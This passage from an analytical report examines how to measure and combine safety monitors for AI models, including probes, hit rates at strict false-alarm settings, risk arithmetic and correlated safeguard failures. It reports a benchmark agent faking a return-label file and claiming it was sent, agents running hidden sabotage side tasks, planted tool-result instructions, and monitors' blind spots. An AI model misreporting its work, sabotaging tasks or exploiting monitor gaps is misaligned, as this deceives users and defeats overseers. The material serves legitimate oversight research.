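This metric doesn't depend on the base rate or the threshold. That makes it convenient for comparing detectors in general, but a developer uses a detector at one threshold, usually a strict one.

AUROC is the area under the curve that plots a detector's hit rate against its false-alarm rate, with both running from 0 to 1. False-alarm rates below 1% take up only a hundredth of the curve's width, so a detector that caught nothing in that range and everything beyond it would have an AUROC of 0.99. That detector would be useless to a developer that could tolerate only 1% false alarms.

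Staff time often decides how many false alarms are tolerable. Suppose a monitor checks a million actions a day, nearly all of them harmless, and the reviewers can look into 1,000 flags. The false-alarm rate then has to stay below about 0.1%, whatever that does to the hit rate. At 5%, the reviewers would receive 50,000 flags a day and would have to ignore 98% of them. Automatic blocking doesn't remove the limit. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, point out that a monitor that blocks too many conversations makes the service unusable. (In an audit, the cost of a false alarm may be a delay to a safe model.)

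Google DeepMind faced this problem with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal states. The model computes those states anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes to spot requests for help with cyberattacks, and their work informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini. They chose each threshold by minimising a weighted sum of errors that gave the most weight to false alarms on harmless traffic. To make limited review capacity go further, they accepted the probe's classification when its score was clearly high or low and sent only the uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to a language model. The combination made fewer errors than the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars are wide.

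False alarms also accumulate when a monitor checks the same task many times. If each check of a harmless task has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. Gao calculates this as 40% for ten checks and 64% for twenty. Real checks of one task are rarely independent, so the true figure can be lower, but not below 5%. To interpret a false-alarm rate, readers therefore need to know whether it applies to a step, a conversation or a whole task.

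### What recent probes caught

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents errands in simulated everyday apps and put obstacles or conflicting instructions in their way. Some agents then misreported what they had done. One could not forward a return label because the attachment was unreadable, so it wrote its own text file under the original filename, sent that, and told the user it had sent the printable label.

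The researchers trained a probe to detect false claims like this. They replayed the transcripts through a second model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied the probe to its internal states. On runs by Gemini agents, the probe had an AUROC of 0.979, but that figure alone doesn't show how sharply detection fell at stricter false-alarm settings. At a 5% setting, the probe caught all 37 runs that contained false claims. At 2% it caught 21 (56.8%), and at 1% only seven (18.9%).

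These rates are rough because they come from only 37 cases. The 95% interval runs from about 41% to 71% at the 2% setting, and from about 10% to 34% at the 1% setting. Zhang and colleagues counted hits per run but set the false-alarm rate per turn, and the agents in the benchmark took 16 turns on average. If false alarms on different turns were independent, an honest run of that length would trigger at least one about 15% of the time at the 1% setting and 56% of the time at the 5% setting. False alarms probably cluster in certain runs, which would lower those figures, but the perfect hit rate may still come with more false alarms than a developer could accept.

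#### Internal states against observable behaviour

Gao measured what internal states add to observable behaviour by comparing monitors that used observable information, internal states, or both. He set the thresholds on separate data to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate would be no more than 5%.

Adding internal states raised the hit rate for spotting high-stakes requests from 37.7% to 64.2%, which cut misses by 43%. For predicting whether a model would refuse a request, the hit rate rose from 61.3% to 71.9%, which cut misses by 27%. The same improvements look much smaller in AUROC, which rose from 0.940 to 0.957 on the first task and from 0.899 to 0.935 on the second.

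On the high-stakes task, the observable monitor used only the wording of the request, and a better text monitor would have reduced the gain from adding internal states. When Gao allowed 10% false alarms, the gains on the two tasks shrank to 7.6 and 4.1 points, and the 7.6-point gain was not statistically significant. Neither task involves misbehaviour, since a high-stakes request can be innocent and a refusal is often the right response.

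The internal states added no measurable benefit on a task closer to real danger. An agent read tool results containing planted instructions, and the monitors had to predict whether it would carry them out. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 dangerous cases at the 5% setting. Gao set thresholds for a 10% false-alarm rate, but they produced rates of 18.7% to 20% on the test cases, which apparently differed from the cases he used to set them.

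For a fourth task, Gao declined to set a threshold because he had only 23 independent safe cases. To be 95% confident that a false-alarm rate is at most 5%, a researcher needs at least 59 independent safe cases, all scoring no higher than the threshold, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. By the same formula, a 1% limit takes 299 cases and a 0.1% limit takes 2,995. Many test sets are too small to confirm the low false-alarm rates that monitoring requires.

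The detector with the higher AUROC can even be the worse choice. In an exploratory test on the refusal task, Gao retrained a probe to focus on false-alarm rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting its hit rate rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, and it raised fewer false alarms. A version of the method aimed at the 5% setting made results worse, so the method doesn't reliably help.

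In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) report similar gains in AUROC but different gains in hit rate. They trained probes on ten or fewer examples of the thing to detect and tried adding many ordinary examples. This raised AUROC by 0.045 for spam emails and 0.055 for dishonest answers, but at a 1% false-alarm rate, the hit rate rose by 9.3 points for spam and only 3.4 points for dishonest answers. Half of the cases in their test sets were positive. This does not bias AUROC or the hit rate at a given false-alarm rate, but using those test sets to estimate the chance that a flag is right would give a far higher figure than in real use, where positives are rarer.

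#### Probes for sabotage and misuse

The October 2026 sabotage study, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues), is considerably more favourable to probes. The researchers trained probes on transcripts with and without statements that a model had reason to know were false. The full collection has 163,016 transcripts. They then tested the probes on agents doing ordinary tasks with tools. In some runs, they had also told the agent to pursue a hidden side task, such as slipping an unauthorised payment in among legitimate ones. After each step, they appended the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".

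In SHADE-Arena, a set of such scenarios, their strongest probes reached an AUROC of 0.987. With an agent built on the model Qwen3.5-397B, the best probe caught 73.0% of the steps from the start of the sabotage onwards at a 1% false-alarm rate, 83.3% at 2% and 93.6% at 5%. Compared with the AgentDecept probe, AUROC is higher by less than 0.01, and the hit rate at the 1% setting is almost four times as high. (The two studies count hits and false alarms differently, so the comparison is loose.)

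A second set of tasks, BashArena, allows a cleaner comparison because the detectors scored the same steps. All of them monitored the Qwen agent, and the text monitors received its actions but not its reasoning.

| Detector | AUROC | Hit rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.980 | 73% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, reading the transcript | 0.976 | 35% |
| The agent's own model, reading the transcript | 0.957 | 42% |
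| GPT-6.1 Sol, reading the transcript | 0.937 | No usable threshold |

Replacing Haiku with the probe would raise AUROC by 0.004 and remove 58% of the misses. The agent's own model caught more than Haiku despite a lower AUROC. GPT-6.1 Sol could not work at a 1% false-alarm rate because too many harmless steps received the maximum suspicion score, either from the model itself or because its provider blocked the request, which the researchers counted as the maximum. Finer scores and fewer blocked requests might therefore improve the text monitors a good deal without improving their understanding of what the agent is doing.

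Hollinsworth and colleagues set the thresholds on the same steps they used to measure the hit rates, which makes every detector look better than it would on new steps. The results also depend on the agent. With Nemotron-3 Ultra, another large model, the best probe caught 45.6% of the sabotage steps in SHADE-Arena at a 1% false-alarm rate. The researchers warn that false alarms may be a problem in realistic use. Runs with Nemotron lasted about 47 steps on average, so a 1% rate per step could mean a false alarm in about 38% of honest runs of that length if the steps were independent. But a monitor has several chances to catch a long act of sabotage, and one hit may be enough if it comes early.

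Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI tested detectors for users seeking a model's help with cyberattacks. They set the detectors to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set. On new sessions, their probe caught 93.1% of the harmful passages, while a text monitor using the model Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. The probe therefore caught about 20 percentage points more of the harmful passages and missed about three quarters fewer. It flagged 5.4% of the new harmless sessions, close to the intended limit.

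The probe flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions at the same threshold. The false-alarm rate therefore depends partly on the traffic, and a developer whose users mostly write harmless code could use a more sensitive setting than one chosen from the test data alone.

A third test set, made up of single requests, reversed the comparison at low false-alarm rates. The probe still had the highest AUROC, 0.962. At the strictest setting, it caught 67.6% of harmful requests and flagged 15 of 750 harmless ones. A text monitor using GLM-5.3 Flash caught 62.2% and flagged two. If one request in a thousand were harmful, about 3% of the probe's flags would be correct, compared with about 19% of the text monitor's, though the second figure is uncertain because it is based on only two false alarms. A developer with few reviewers would do better with the text monitor, while one with plenty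 might prefer the probe because it catches more harmful requests.

### What a paper has to report

To convert a reported gain into a change in risk, a reader needs the following:

- The hit rate with and without the tool, on comparable cases and at the same false-alarm rate. Otherwise the gain may only mean that the reviewer flagged more readily.
- The false-alarm rate that the researchers actually observed on realistic harmless cases, with a threshold that they had chosen on other data.
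- The unit behind each rate (a model, a task, a conversation or a single step) and the number of checks per unit.
- The number of independent dangerous and safe cases, since 37 of one or 23 of the other leave a lot of room for luck.
- What the comparison reviewer could see. A gain over a monitor that looks only at wording says little about the gain over a capable model that reads the whole transcript.
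- When the alarm comes. Ho and colleagues give a defence no credit for detecting an attack after the victim has complied, and a monitor that flags a harmful action after it has taken effect deserves little more.

A reader can calculate the relative fall in misses without knowing the base rate. The chance that a flag is right does depend on the base rate, so Ho and colleagues recommend reporting that chance across a plausible range of base rates.

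## From missed dangers to the probability of catastrophe

A dangerous model that passes an audit may still do no harm. It may never encounter the situation in which it would misbehave, or people may stop it in time. A catastrophe can also come from models that no audit for hidden behaviour would have flagged. Converting an audit's miss rate into a probability of catastrophe therefore requires estimating how likely each of these possibilities is.

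### The risk chain

For a single audited model, the calculation is:

risk = b × (1 − h) × c + u

As before, b is the base rate and h is the hit rate, so 1 − h is the miss rate. The new terms are c, the chance that a missed dangerous model causes a catastrophe, and u, the risk from all routes to catastrophe that the audit does not cover.

In the invented example, b is 5%. Suppose c is 10% and, for now, u is zero. With the old audit, the risk is 0.05 × 0.50 × 0.10, or 0.25%. With the new tool, it is 0.05 × 0.40 × 0.10, or 0.20%. The ten-point gain in the hit rate lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 2,000, a fifth of the original risk.

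The relative reduction of a fifth is easier to defend than the absolute reduction of one in 2,000. If c were 1% instead of 10%, the tool would remove only one chance in 20,000, but that would still be a fifth of the risk, because b and c multiply both the reduction and the original risk and cancel out in the ratio.

They cancel only if the models that the new tool catches are as dangerous as the ones it still misses. There is reason to doubt this, because a model that hides badly from auditors will probably hide badly from everyone else too. Suppose that, of the 250 dangerous models that the old audit missed, 50 are clumsy and have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, while the other 200 are careful and have a 12% chance. The average is still 10%. Catching 50 more models raises the hit rate from 50% to 60%, whichever kind they are. But the risk falls from 0.25% to only 0.24% if they are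 the clumsy ones, a reduction of 4%, and to 0.19% if they are careful ones, a reduction of 24%.

### Routes the audit does not cover

Now suppose that uncovered routes add another 0.25%. Total risk falls from 0.50% to 0.45%, which is a tenth and not a fifth. Even a perfect audit could only halve it. In general:

fall in total risk = s × fall in misses

where s is the share of the total risk that comes from dangerous models the existing audit misses. This share is a ceiling on what any improvement to the audit can achieve. If s is 10%, the new tool removes 2% of the total risk and a perfect one removes 10%.

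Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists several routes to catastrophe that people forget when they estimate the risk from AI. Someone could use an obedient AI to build a biological weapon. Humanity could lose its influence gradually, as people who rely on AI outcompete those who don't. There may also be routes that nobody has thought of. A developer's audit also does nothing about models that other companies release.

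*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly splits existential risk into the part that arises through a specified catastrophe and the part that does not, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human power. It also warns that multiplying capability, autonomy, access and other factors into a single number would hide important differences between mechanisms. An audit for hidden aims may greatly reduce the risk from a model that plans to escape but do nothing about a gradual loss of human influence, so one overall figure for the audit's effect would be misleading.

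The risk that the tools don't cover can easily be the larger share. Harms discusses the estimates of the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI at 2.6% and from misuse at 8%. Simply adding the two makes misalignment about a quarter of the total. On those estimates, tools that halved the risk from misalignment would reduce the total by only about an eighth.

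The calculation itself may also be wrong, and this acts like one more uncovered route. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates the probability of a disaster X has really calculated it on the assumption that the argument, A, is sound. The full probability is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand if it is flawed, the overall probability is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. The chance of a flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and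 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that top journals get, and many flawed papers never need retracting.

Ord and colleagues acknowledge that a mistake in a risk calculation can mean the true risk is lower than calculated, but when the calculated risk is tiny, the true risk can be only slightly lower. Their correction matters much less when the calculated risk is already substantial.

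The invented example lies in between. Suppose there is a 2% chance that its figures are badly wrong, and that the risk is 5% if they are. This adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk with or without the new tool, so the total falls from about 0.35% to 0.30%, a 14% reduction. If better tools eventually brought the calculated risk down to 0.01%, the total would still be about 0.11%. At that stage, a second, independent argument for safety would help more than another improvement in the hit rate.

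### From a flag to an action

Up to this point the developer has held back every model that the audit flagged. If a is the chance that a flag on a dangerous model leads the developer to deal with the danger, the chain becomes:

risk = b × (1 − a × h) × c + u

This assumes that a dangerous model the developer releases despite a flag is as risky as one the audit missed. When a is 80% and there are no uncovered routes, the new tool lowers the risk from 0.30% to 0.26%. Keeping the old audit and acting on every correct flag would lower it to 0.25%. When a is 50%, the new tool removes less than 7% of the risk.

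A developer may understandably hesitate, because only about 24% of the new audit's flags are right. Most investigations will find nothing, and staff may come to expect that. Evidence can also be vague or conflict with other results. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o. Before the launch, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but the automated tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the new version, so OpenAI released it. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions.

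OpenAI says the launch was "the wrong call" and thinks the testers had noticed something that its other tests could not pick up. The testers were mostly concerned about tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem, so this is not a clear case of a developer ignoring a hit. But a more sensitive tester would not have helped much if the company still put the trial results first. OpenAI has since said it will block launches based on such judgements even when the metrics look good. It also restored the earlier version within days, which would not be possible after every kind of failure.

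Even when the behaviour is more dangerous, developers might not act at once. Redwood Research's *Catching AIs red-handed* says the simplest response to catching a model in an escape attempt is to stop using it, and considers it plausible that developers will adopt this as a policy. Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* considers the opposite case, in which a developer knows its model is secretly working against it and deploys it anyway. In the extreme case, a is zero and the evidence has no direct value, though a developer that kept using such a model might still spend far more on containing it, which would be worth something.

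### Ten attempts

A monitor may get many chances to catch the same model. Suppose a dangerous model makes ten attempts at something catastrophic, and a new tool raises the chance of catching each attempt from 50% to 60%. Suppose also that the attempts are independent, so escaping detection once doesn't change the model's chance of escaping it the next time.

If one catch ends the threat because the developer then shuts the model down for good, the model has to go unnoticed ten times in a row. The chance of that, (1 − h)¹⁰, falls from about 0.1% to about 0.01%. Redwood Research adds that once a developer has caught one attempt, catching others is probably easy.

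If one miss is fatal, the monitor has to catch all ten attempts. The chance of disaster is 1 − h¹⁰, where h is the chance of catching each attempt, and it falls only from 99.9% to 99.4%. A developer could face all ten attempts if it blocked each one but left the model running, or if they came from ten different criminals trying to misuse the model.

| Hit rate per attempt | Chance of disaster if one catch ends the threat | Chance of disaster if one miss is fatal |
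|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 60% | 0.01% | 99.4% |
| 90% | One in 10 billion | 65% |
| 99% | Negligible | 9.6% |
| 99.2% | Negligible | 7.7% |

The last two rows show that small gains can matter even when one miss is fatal. At a hit rate of 50%, at least one miss in ten attempts is practically certain, even with a tool that removes a fifth of the misses. At 99%, misses are rare enough that removing a fifth of them also removes about a fifth of the risk. Raising the hit rate from 99% to 99.2% therefore reduces the chance of disaster by more than raising it from 50% to 60%, at the top of the table.

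Many harmful projects take several steps, so their chance of success also depends on how much progress is lost when an attempt fails. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) models tasks that an AI agent can complete only by passing a series of milestones in order. The same model works for an agent that has to get past a monitor. Suppose a harmful task has four steps, the monitor blocks 95% of attempts at each one, and the agent can make 100 attempts at steps in total. The agent has about a 0.06% chance of finishing the task if every block sends it back to the beginning, and a 74% chance if it keeps its progress.

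Raising the hit rate to 96% removes nearly 60% of the risk when a block erases progress, but only 23% when it does not. Resetting the agent's workspace after each block would therefore reduce risk far more than improving the detector. Interpreting test results also depends on whether failure erases progress. In one published test, an agent failed ten times at each of four milestones. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, this record can support a claim of at most 1% risk over 169 attempts if failure erases all progress, but over only 10 attempts if it erases none.

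In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, Lohn (2025) considers computer attackers who learn as they go. In one example, an attacker must break fifteen defences, with a 5% chance of breaking the current one on each try. Each failed try has a 5% chance of alerting the defender, who then removes the attacker and repairs everything. Lohn calculates that, with 100,000 separate attackers, the chance that any gets through unnoticed is less than 5%.

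That figure is much too low, because it assumes that every attacker needs the average number of tries, when some will be lucky and need fewer. An attacker breaks any one defence before triggering an alert about 51% of the time, and so gets past all fifteen about once in 22,000 campaigns. Out of 100,000 attackers, four or five would probably succeed. Lohn is still right that small improvements in detection can offset large numbers of attackers. Raising the chance of an alert from 5% to 6% cuts the expected number of successful attackers from about 4.5 to 1.1, and raising it to 10% cuts the number to about 0.01.

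### When the same miss happens every time

These results depend heavily on the attempts being independent. Lohn observes that copies of the same cyberattack usually all succeed or all fail against a given target. If a model's ten attempts behaved this way, they would count as one attempt, and the tool would lower the chance of disaster from 50% to 40% whether one catch ended the threat or one miss was fatal. Assuming independence therefore understates the danger when one catch ends the threat and overstates it when one miss is fatal.

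A shared cause is enough to produce this effect. In an example from Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, all attempts succeed if a hidden condition holds, and all fail if it doesn't. If the condition has a 10% chance of holding, the chance that two attempts in a row both succeed is also 10%, compared with 1% if the attempts were independent. For a monitor, the condition might be that the model plans its actions in a form the monitor cannot read.

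Suppose that 10% of dangerous models lie in a blind spot, a class of cases that a tool misses every time. The old tool's overall hit rate of 50% then means that it catches none of the models in the blind spot and about 56% of the rest. The table gives the chance that a dangerous model goes unnoticed ten times, assuming one catch would end the threat.

| Tool | Average hit rate | Chance of going unnoticed ten times |
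|---|---|---|
| Old tool | 50% | 10.03% |
| New tool that catches more models outside the blind spot | 60% | 10.00% |
| New tool that catches every model in the blind spot and is otherwise unchanged | 60% | 0.03% |

The blind spot puts a floor of 10% under the risk of going unnoticed, and repetition cannot lower it. A gain of ten points outside the blind spot makes almost no difference, because ten attempts were already enough to catch nearly all of those models. The same gain inside it removes almost the whole risk. (Different safeguards can share a blind spot as well, so adding another one does not always help.)

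Researchers can distinguish these two new tools by running each one many times on the same test models and reporting the results for each model, but not by reporting only average hit rates. Sheshadri and colleagues reported such results in AuditBench, where the auditing agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. If that had been its chance with every model, ten runs would have found the hidden behaviour at least once 99% of the time. But with the model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in only one run out of 16. At that rate, ten runs would have found the behaviour less than half the time. This is not strictly a blind spot, and one success in 16 gives only a rough estimate, but an auditor who relied on the average would be far too confident in repeated audits.

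### An estimate of humanity's chances

Some philosophers have used a product of this kind to estimate the risk from AI as a whole. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways in which humanity might survive:

- Scientific obstacles prevent AI systems from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make them so.
- Extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals do not lead them to destroy humanity.
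- Some of these systems do have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them. Cappelen and colleagues call this oversight.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four layers fail, so they multiply the four chances of failure, each calculated assuming the earlier layers have failed. They define destruction as extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, or a loss of people's ability to control their own lives, within the next few thousand years.

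If each layer has a 50% chance of working, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If each has a 90% chance, it is 0.01%, and if each has a 10% chance, it is about 66%. Giving the layers different values produces results such as 21.6% and 47.9%. Cappelen and colleagues think the difficulties facing each layer rule out the most optimistic figure, and that the overall chance is probably at least 5%. They argue that if someone thinks there is an 80% chance that at least one of the first two layers works, they can only keep the total below 5% by believing that alignment or oversight would work at least 75% of the time.

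We can use the same product to estimate how much better oversight might help. In the next table, oversight's chance of success rises from 50% to 60%, while the other three layers are given the values that Cappelen and colleagues assign to a strong optimist, a moderate optimist and a pessimist in turn.

| Chance that each of the other three layers works | Chance of destruction, oversight at 50% | Chance of destruction, oversight at 60% | Reduction in percentage points |
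|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.05% | 0.04% | 0.01 |
| 50% | 6.25% | 5.00% | 1.25 |
| 10% | 36.5% | 29.2% | 7.3 |

Everyone in the table agrees that the improvement removes a fifth of the risk, but their estimates of that reduction in percentage points differ by a factor of 729. They therefore also differ on how much money or delay the improvement would justify.

An interpretability tool with a ten-point higher hit rate would not usually produce a ten-point improvement in this sense. Oversight here must work for thousands of years against systems of any ability and include a reliable way to switch them off. Cappelen and colleagues expect small risks to add up over such a period because most safeguards depend at some point on a fallible person or device. They also expect developers to respond to safe systems by building more powerful ones, which would offset some of the gain.

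Their arithmetic also contains two slips. They say that if each layer has a 5% to 25% chance of working, the chance of destruction ranges from about 24% to 81%, but the lower figure should be 32% (0.75⁴). It would be 24% with five layers. They also say that the strong optimist's estimate of the chance of survival is 6,561 times the pessimist's. That is the ratio between their estimates of the chance of destruction, while their estimates of the chance of survival differ by a factor of about three. Neither slip affects the argument, but Ord and colleagues have this kind of error in mind when they recommend allowing for mistaken calculations.

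### Objections to multiplying guesses

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, calls this way of estimating probabilities the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example is a 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each about a 50% chance, and arrived at 2% overall. After Trump had passed four of the stages, the method implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, while prediction markets put the chance at 74%.

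Yudkowsky sees three common mistakes. People adjust their estimates too little when they imagine that the earlier stages have happened, they overlook other routes to the same outcome, and they prefer moderate probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make anything look unlikely. All three can occur in the risk chain for audits. An analyst who knows that a model has deceived a good audit should expect it to be unusually capable of deception and raise c. Other routes to the outcome belong in u. Round figures such as the 10% for c are the kind of moderate guess that Yudkowsky warns about.

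Harms raises the same objections to the 2.6% estimate, which the blogger got by multiplying five guesses about how a catastrophe could fail to happen. One guess is a 60% chance that people would catch a dangerous AI in a near miss and shut it down. That 60% has to cover detecting the AI, deciding to act, and banning such systems worldwide for long enough to solve the problem.

Harms also shows that the method can exaggerate a danger. Someone might think it reasonable to give humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI each year, given that it survived the year before, but this implies a 63% chance that AI kills everyone within a century. Dividing the path to disaster into more stages tends to lower the estimated risk, while dividing the path to safety tends to raise it.

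There are good replies to this criticism. The blogger says that his figures do take the earlier stages into account, and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply. Jeff Kaufman, whose estimate of the odds of reviving frozen bodies Yudkowsky had criticised, wanted to see how the method performs in practice before anyone called it a fallacy. Another commenter recalled that the best forecasters in a large prediction tournament had used it all the time. It seems fairer to call multiplying the stages' probabilities risky than to call it a fallacy, and the risk is smaller when the list is short and someone can partly measure the probabilities.

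For AI, though, hardly anyone can measure them. Ord and colleagues think that even crude guesses about the chance of a flawed argument can improve an estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor are less hopeful. Their *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* points out that no model can calculate the probability that it is wrong, so a forecaster who allows for model error ends up with a guess, however careful the rest of the work was.

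Even so, a developer can often judge a tool without separate values for b, c and u. It needs to know how much the tool reduces misses, which researchers can at least estimate on test models, and s, the share of the total risk that comes from models the developer's audit misses. If the developer acts on every flag and the newly caught models are typical of the missed ones, a tool that removes a fifth of the misses removes 10% of the total risk when s is 50%, and 1% when s is 5%. The value of s is still a guess, but anyone who disagrees with it can substitute their own estimate.

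## Adding a tool to existing safeguards: independent and shared errors

Developers rarely depend on a single safeguard. They may combine audits with monitoring and human review so that people stay safe even when some of these fail. Engineers call this defence in depth. An added tool reduces risk only by catching dangerous cases that all the other safeguards miss. Its marginal value is the share of those cases that it catches.

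In the invented example, the old audit catches 250 of the 500 dangerous models, and the new tool catches 50 of the 250 that the audit misses, so the tool's marginal value is 20%. The tool's hit rate when used alone could be anywhere from 10%, if it catches only those 50 models, to 60%, if it also catches all 250 that the audit catches.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much the benefit of combining safeguards depends on whether they fail in the same cases. If ten safeguards each failed 10% of the time and their failures were independent, all ten would fail in only one in ten billion cases. If they always failed together, they would all fail in 10% of cases, and nine of the ten would add no protection.

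### How correlation changes the joint miss rate

For two safeguards that check the same cases, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give an exact formula for everything between those extremes:

chance that both miss = m₁ × m₂ + ρ × √(m₁ × (1 − m₁) × m₂ × (1 − m₂))

m₁ and m₂ are the miss rates of the two safeguards, and their product is the chance that both miss if their errors are independent. ρ (rho) is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if a miss by one doesn't change the chance that the other misses, and 1 if they miss exactly the same cases. The square root measures how much the misses vary from case to case, and converts the correlation into a probability.

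Suppose an existing safeguard misses 10% of dangerous cases, and a developer adds another that also misses 10%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both miss a dangerous case is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. If the developer instead adds a tool that misses 40% of dangerous cases, but whose errors are independent of the existing safeguard's, the chance that both miss is 0.1 × 0.4, or 4%, so adding the weaker tool leaves fewer dangerous cases undetected.

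| Miss rate of the added tool | Correlation with the existing safeguard | Missed by both | Marginal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 40% | 0 | 4.0% | 60% |
| 40% | 0.1 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 40% | 0.41 | 10.0% | 0% |

A correlation of only 0.1 is enough to remove the weaker tool's advantage. At 0.41 the tool adds nothing, because it misses everything the existing safeguard misses. That is also the highest correlation these two can have, since safeguards with different miss rates can't miss exactly the same cases. The same correlation can have a very different effect on another pair. If two safeguards each miss 10%, a correlation of 0.41 still leaves the added one with a marginal value of 53%.

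### When a weak signal is worth adding

The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda doubts that any current approach will be highly reliable against superintelligent systems, but he thinks interpretability can be a useful layer of defence. He argues that a tool can add value even if it is no more accurate than existing methods, provided it gives some signal and its errors are not correlated with theirs.

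The arithmetic supports him, because when errors are independent, a tool's hit rate on the dangerous cases that everything else missed is the same as its overall hit rate. Even a tool that catches only 20% of dangerous cases catches 20% of the missed ones. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that positively correlated errors shrink the gain, but an added safeguard still helps if it blocks anything that the existing one lets through.

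A tool's errors can be independent of the old audit's just because they are random, so independence doesn't show that the tool meets the requirement of "some signal." Suppose a developer in the invented example flags 20% of all models at random. This catches about 50 of the 250 dangerous models that the old audit missed, as many as the new tool catches. But it also flags about 1,710 of the safe models that the audit cleared, or 34 false alarms for each extra hit. A detector with the same 20% hit rate and an independent false-alarm rate of 2% would flag only 171 of those safe models, or about 3.4 for each extra hit, which is slightly better than the old audit's 3.8.

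The gain also depends on how the developer combines the tools. The formula applies when a flag from either tool is enough to trigger action. Nanda also suggests using cheap probes as a first layer that triggers a more expensive test. A dangerous case then gets through if either stage misses it. If each stage misses 10%, the combined miss rate is 19% when their errors are independent and 14.5% when the correlation is 0.5, so shared errors help in this arrangement. An independent first stage that misses 40% would raise the combined rate to 46%. The cascade saves money compared with running the expensive test on every case, but it can't catch anything that test would have missed.

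Developers can reduce what the first stage misses by setting it to flag very readily, since a false alarm there only triggers another check. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an early version of Anthropic's system that did this, in which the first classifier sent about 10% of traffic to the second. The final version uses a probe as the first stage and combines a probe with a text classifier in the second. The probe therefore saves money in the first stage and can add to what the text classifier catches in the second.

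### Independently written programs that fail together

In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make critical software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and combining the programs' outputs by vote. They expected the programs to fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, then ran every program on the same million test cases.

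Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Independent failures would have produced only about 127 such tests, according to a blog post, Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two tests, eight programs failed together.

Four students made the same mistake of assuming that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which goes wrong in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers. But *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* explains that programs also failed together because of faults that looked unrelated and sat in different parts of the code. Inspecting two safeguards for common flaws is therefore not enough to show that they fail independently.

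Critics blamed the students' methods, but a team led by NASA found dependent failures in another 20 programs. Redundancy still helped in the original experiment, where voting among three programs reduced the average failure rate from 0.07% to 0.004%, a factor of about 18. If the failures had been independent, the rate would have fallen much further, to about 0.0001%.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They accepted 48 programs, written in three languages by agents from five systems, and again ran a million tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, against 115 expected. Of the 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems in which both programs failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same tests. Many of the programs drew the circle through three points when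 the task required the smallest circle containing them, which is not always the same circle.

Having programs vote in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But more than half of the original average came from one bad program, whose unusual mistakes the other two programs in its group could easily outvote. Voting did not remove the mistakes that many programs shared, and at the 95th percentile the number of failures fell only from 429 for single programs to 419 for groups of three.

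### Correlations between AI judges and monitors

Modern safeguards often use language models as judges, and buying several judges from different companies might seem an easy way to get independent opinions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39. For k judges with an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent votes that would carry the same information is:

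effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

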